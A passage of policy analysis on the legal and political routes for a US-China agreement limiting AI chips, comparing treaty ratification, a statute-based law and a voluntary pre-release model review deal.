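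The answer could differ for chips the armed forces use. A national total that included the Pentagon's data centres would limit military equipment, and opponents could reasonably call the limit militarily significant. Negotiators could exempt military chips to avoid the statute, but then each country could move chips into the exempt category. American senators would worry more about China doing this, because they would have little idea which Chinese data centres served the military.

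Opponents and supporters of an AI agreement both make arguments that can work against them. Dodge and Hochberg argue that treating AI as a class of weapons is a mistake. If they are right, the statute probably doesn't apply, and a president has more freedom to make the kind of deal they oppose. Supporters who compare an AI agreement with nuclear arms control strengthen the case that it needs approval from Congress.

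A more practical reason for going to Congress is that the government owned the missiles it limited under SALT, but private companies own most American AI chips. A president can order the Air Force to dismantle a silo, but he would probably need a new law to make Google or Microsoft switch off chips they bought legally, whatever the 1961 statute means. A binding cap would therefore most likely take the form of a law that approves the agreement and sets the rules for companies. That law would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate.

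Some senators would still insist on a treaty, as the Senate did in its declarations of the 1990s. If Trump wanted an agreement, he would be better placed than a Democratic president to get it approved as a treaty. Republican senators have overwhelmingly supported the arms treaties with Moscow that presidents of their own party signed, and 17 Democrats have already asked him for an agreement. With 54 Democratic votes, he would need 13 Republicans.

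For now, a voluntary deal is more likely than either. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. He and Xi could each promise to run such reviews and share warnings about dangerous results. Thirty-four senators could not block this deal, and Trump would not have to promise new weapons to win senators' votes. The two leaders could also make it quickly and change its terms as the technology changed.

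The deal would also be weaker because an American company could decline the review and a later president could drop the promise. If the two leaders left it unwritten, like the "joint guardrails", the State Department would have no text to send to Congress, and the two governments could later disagree about what they had promised. Voluntary restraint also works better for preventing increases than for securing cuts. SALT II was never ratified, so Moscow had no legal duty to make the cuts it required. An informal promise might keep American companies from exceeding a limit they had not yet reached, but it is unlikely to make them switch off millions of chips.
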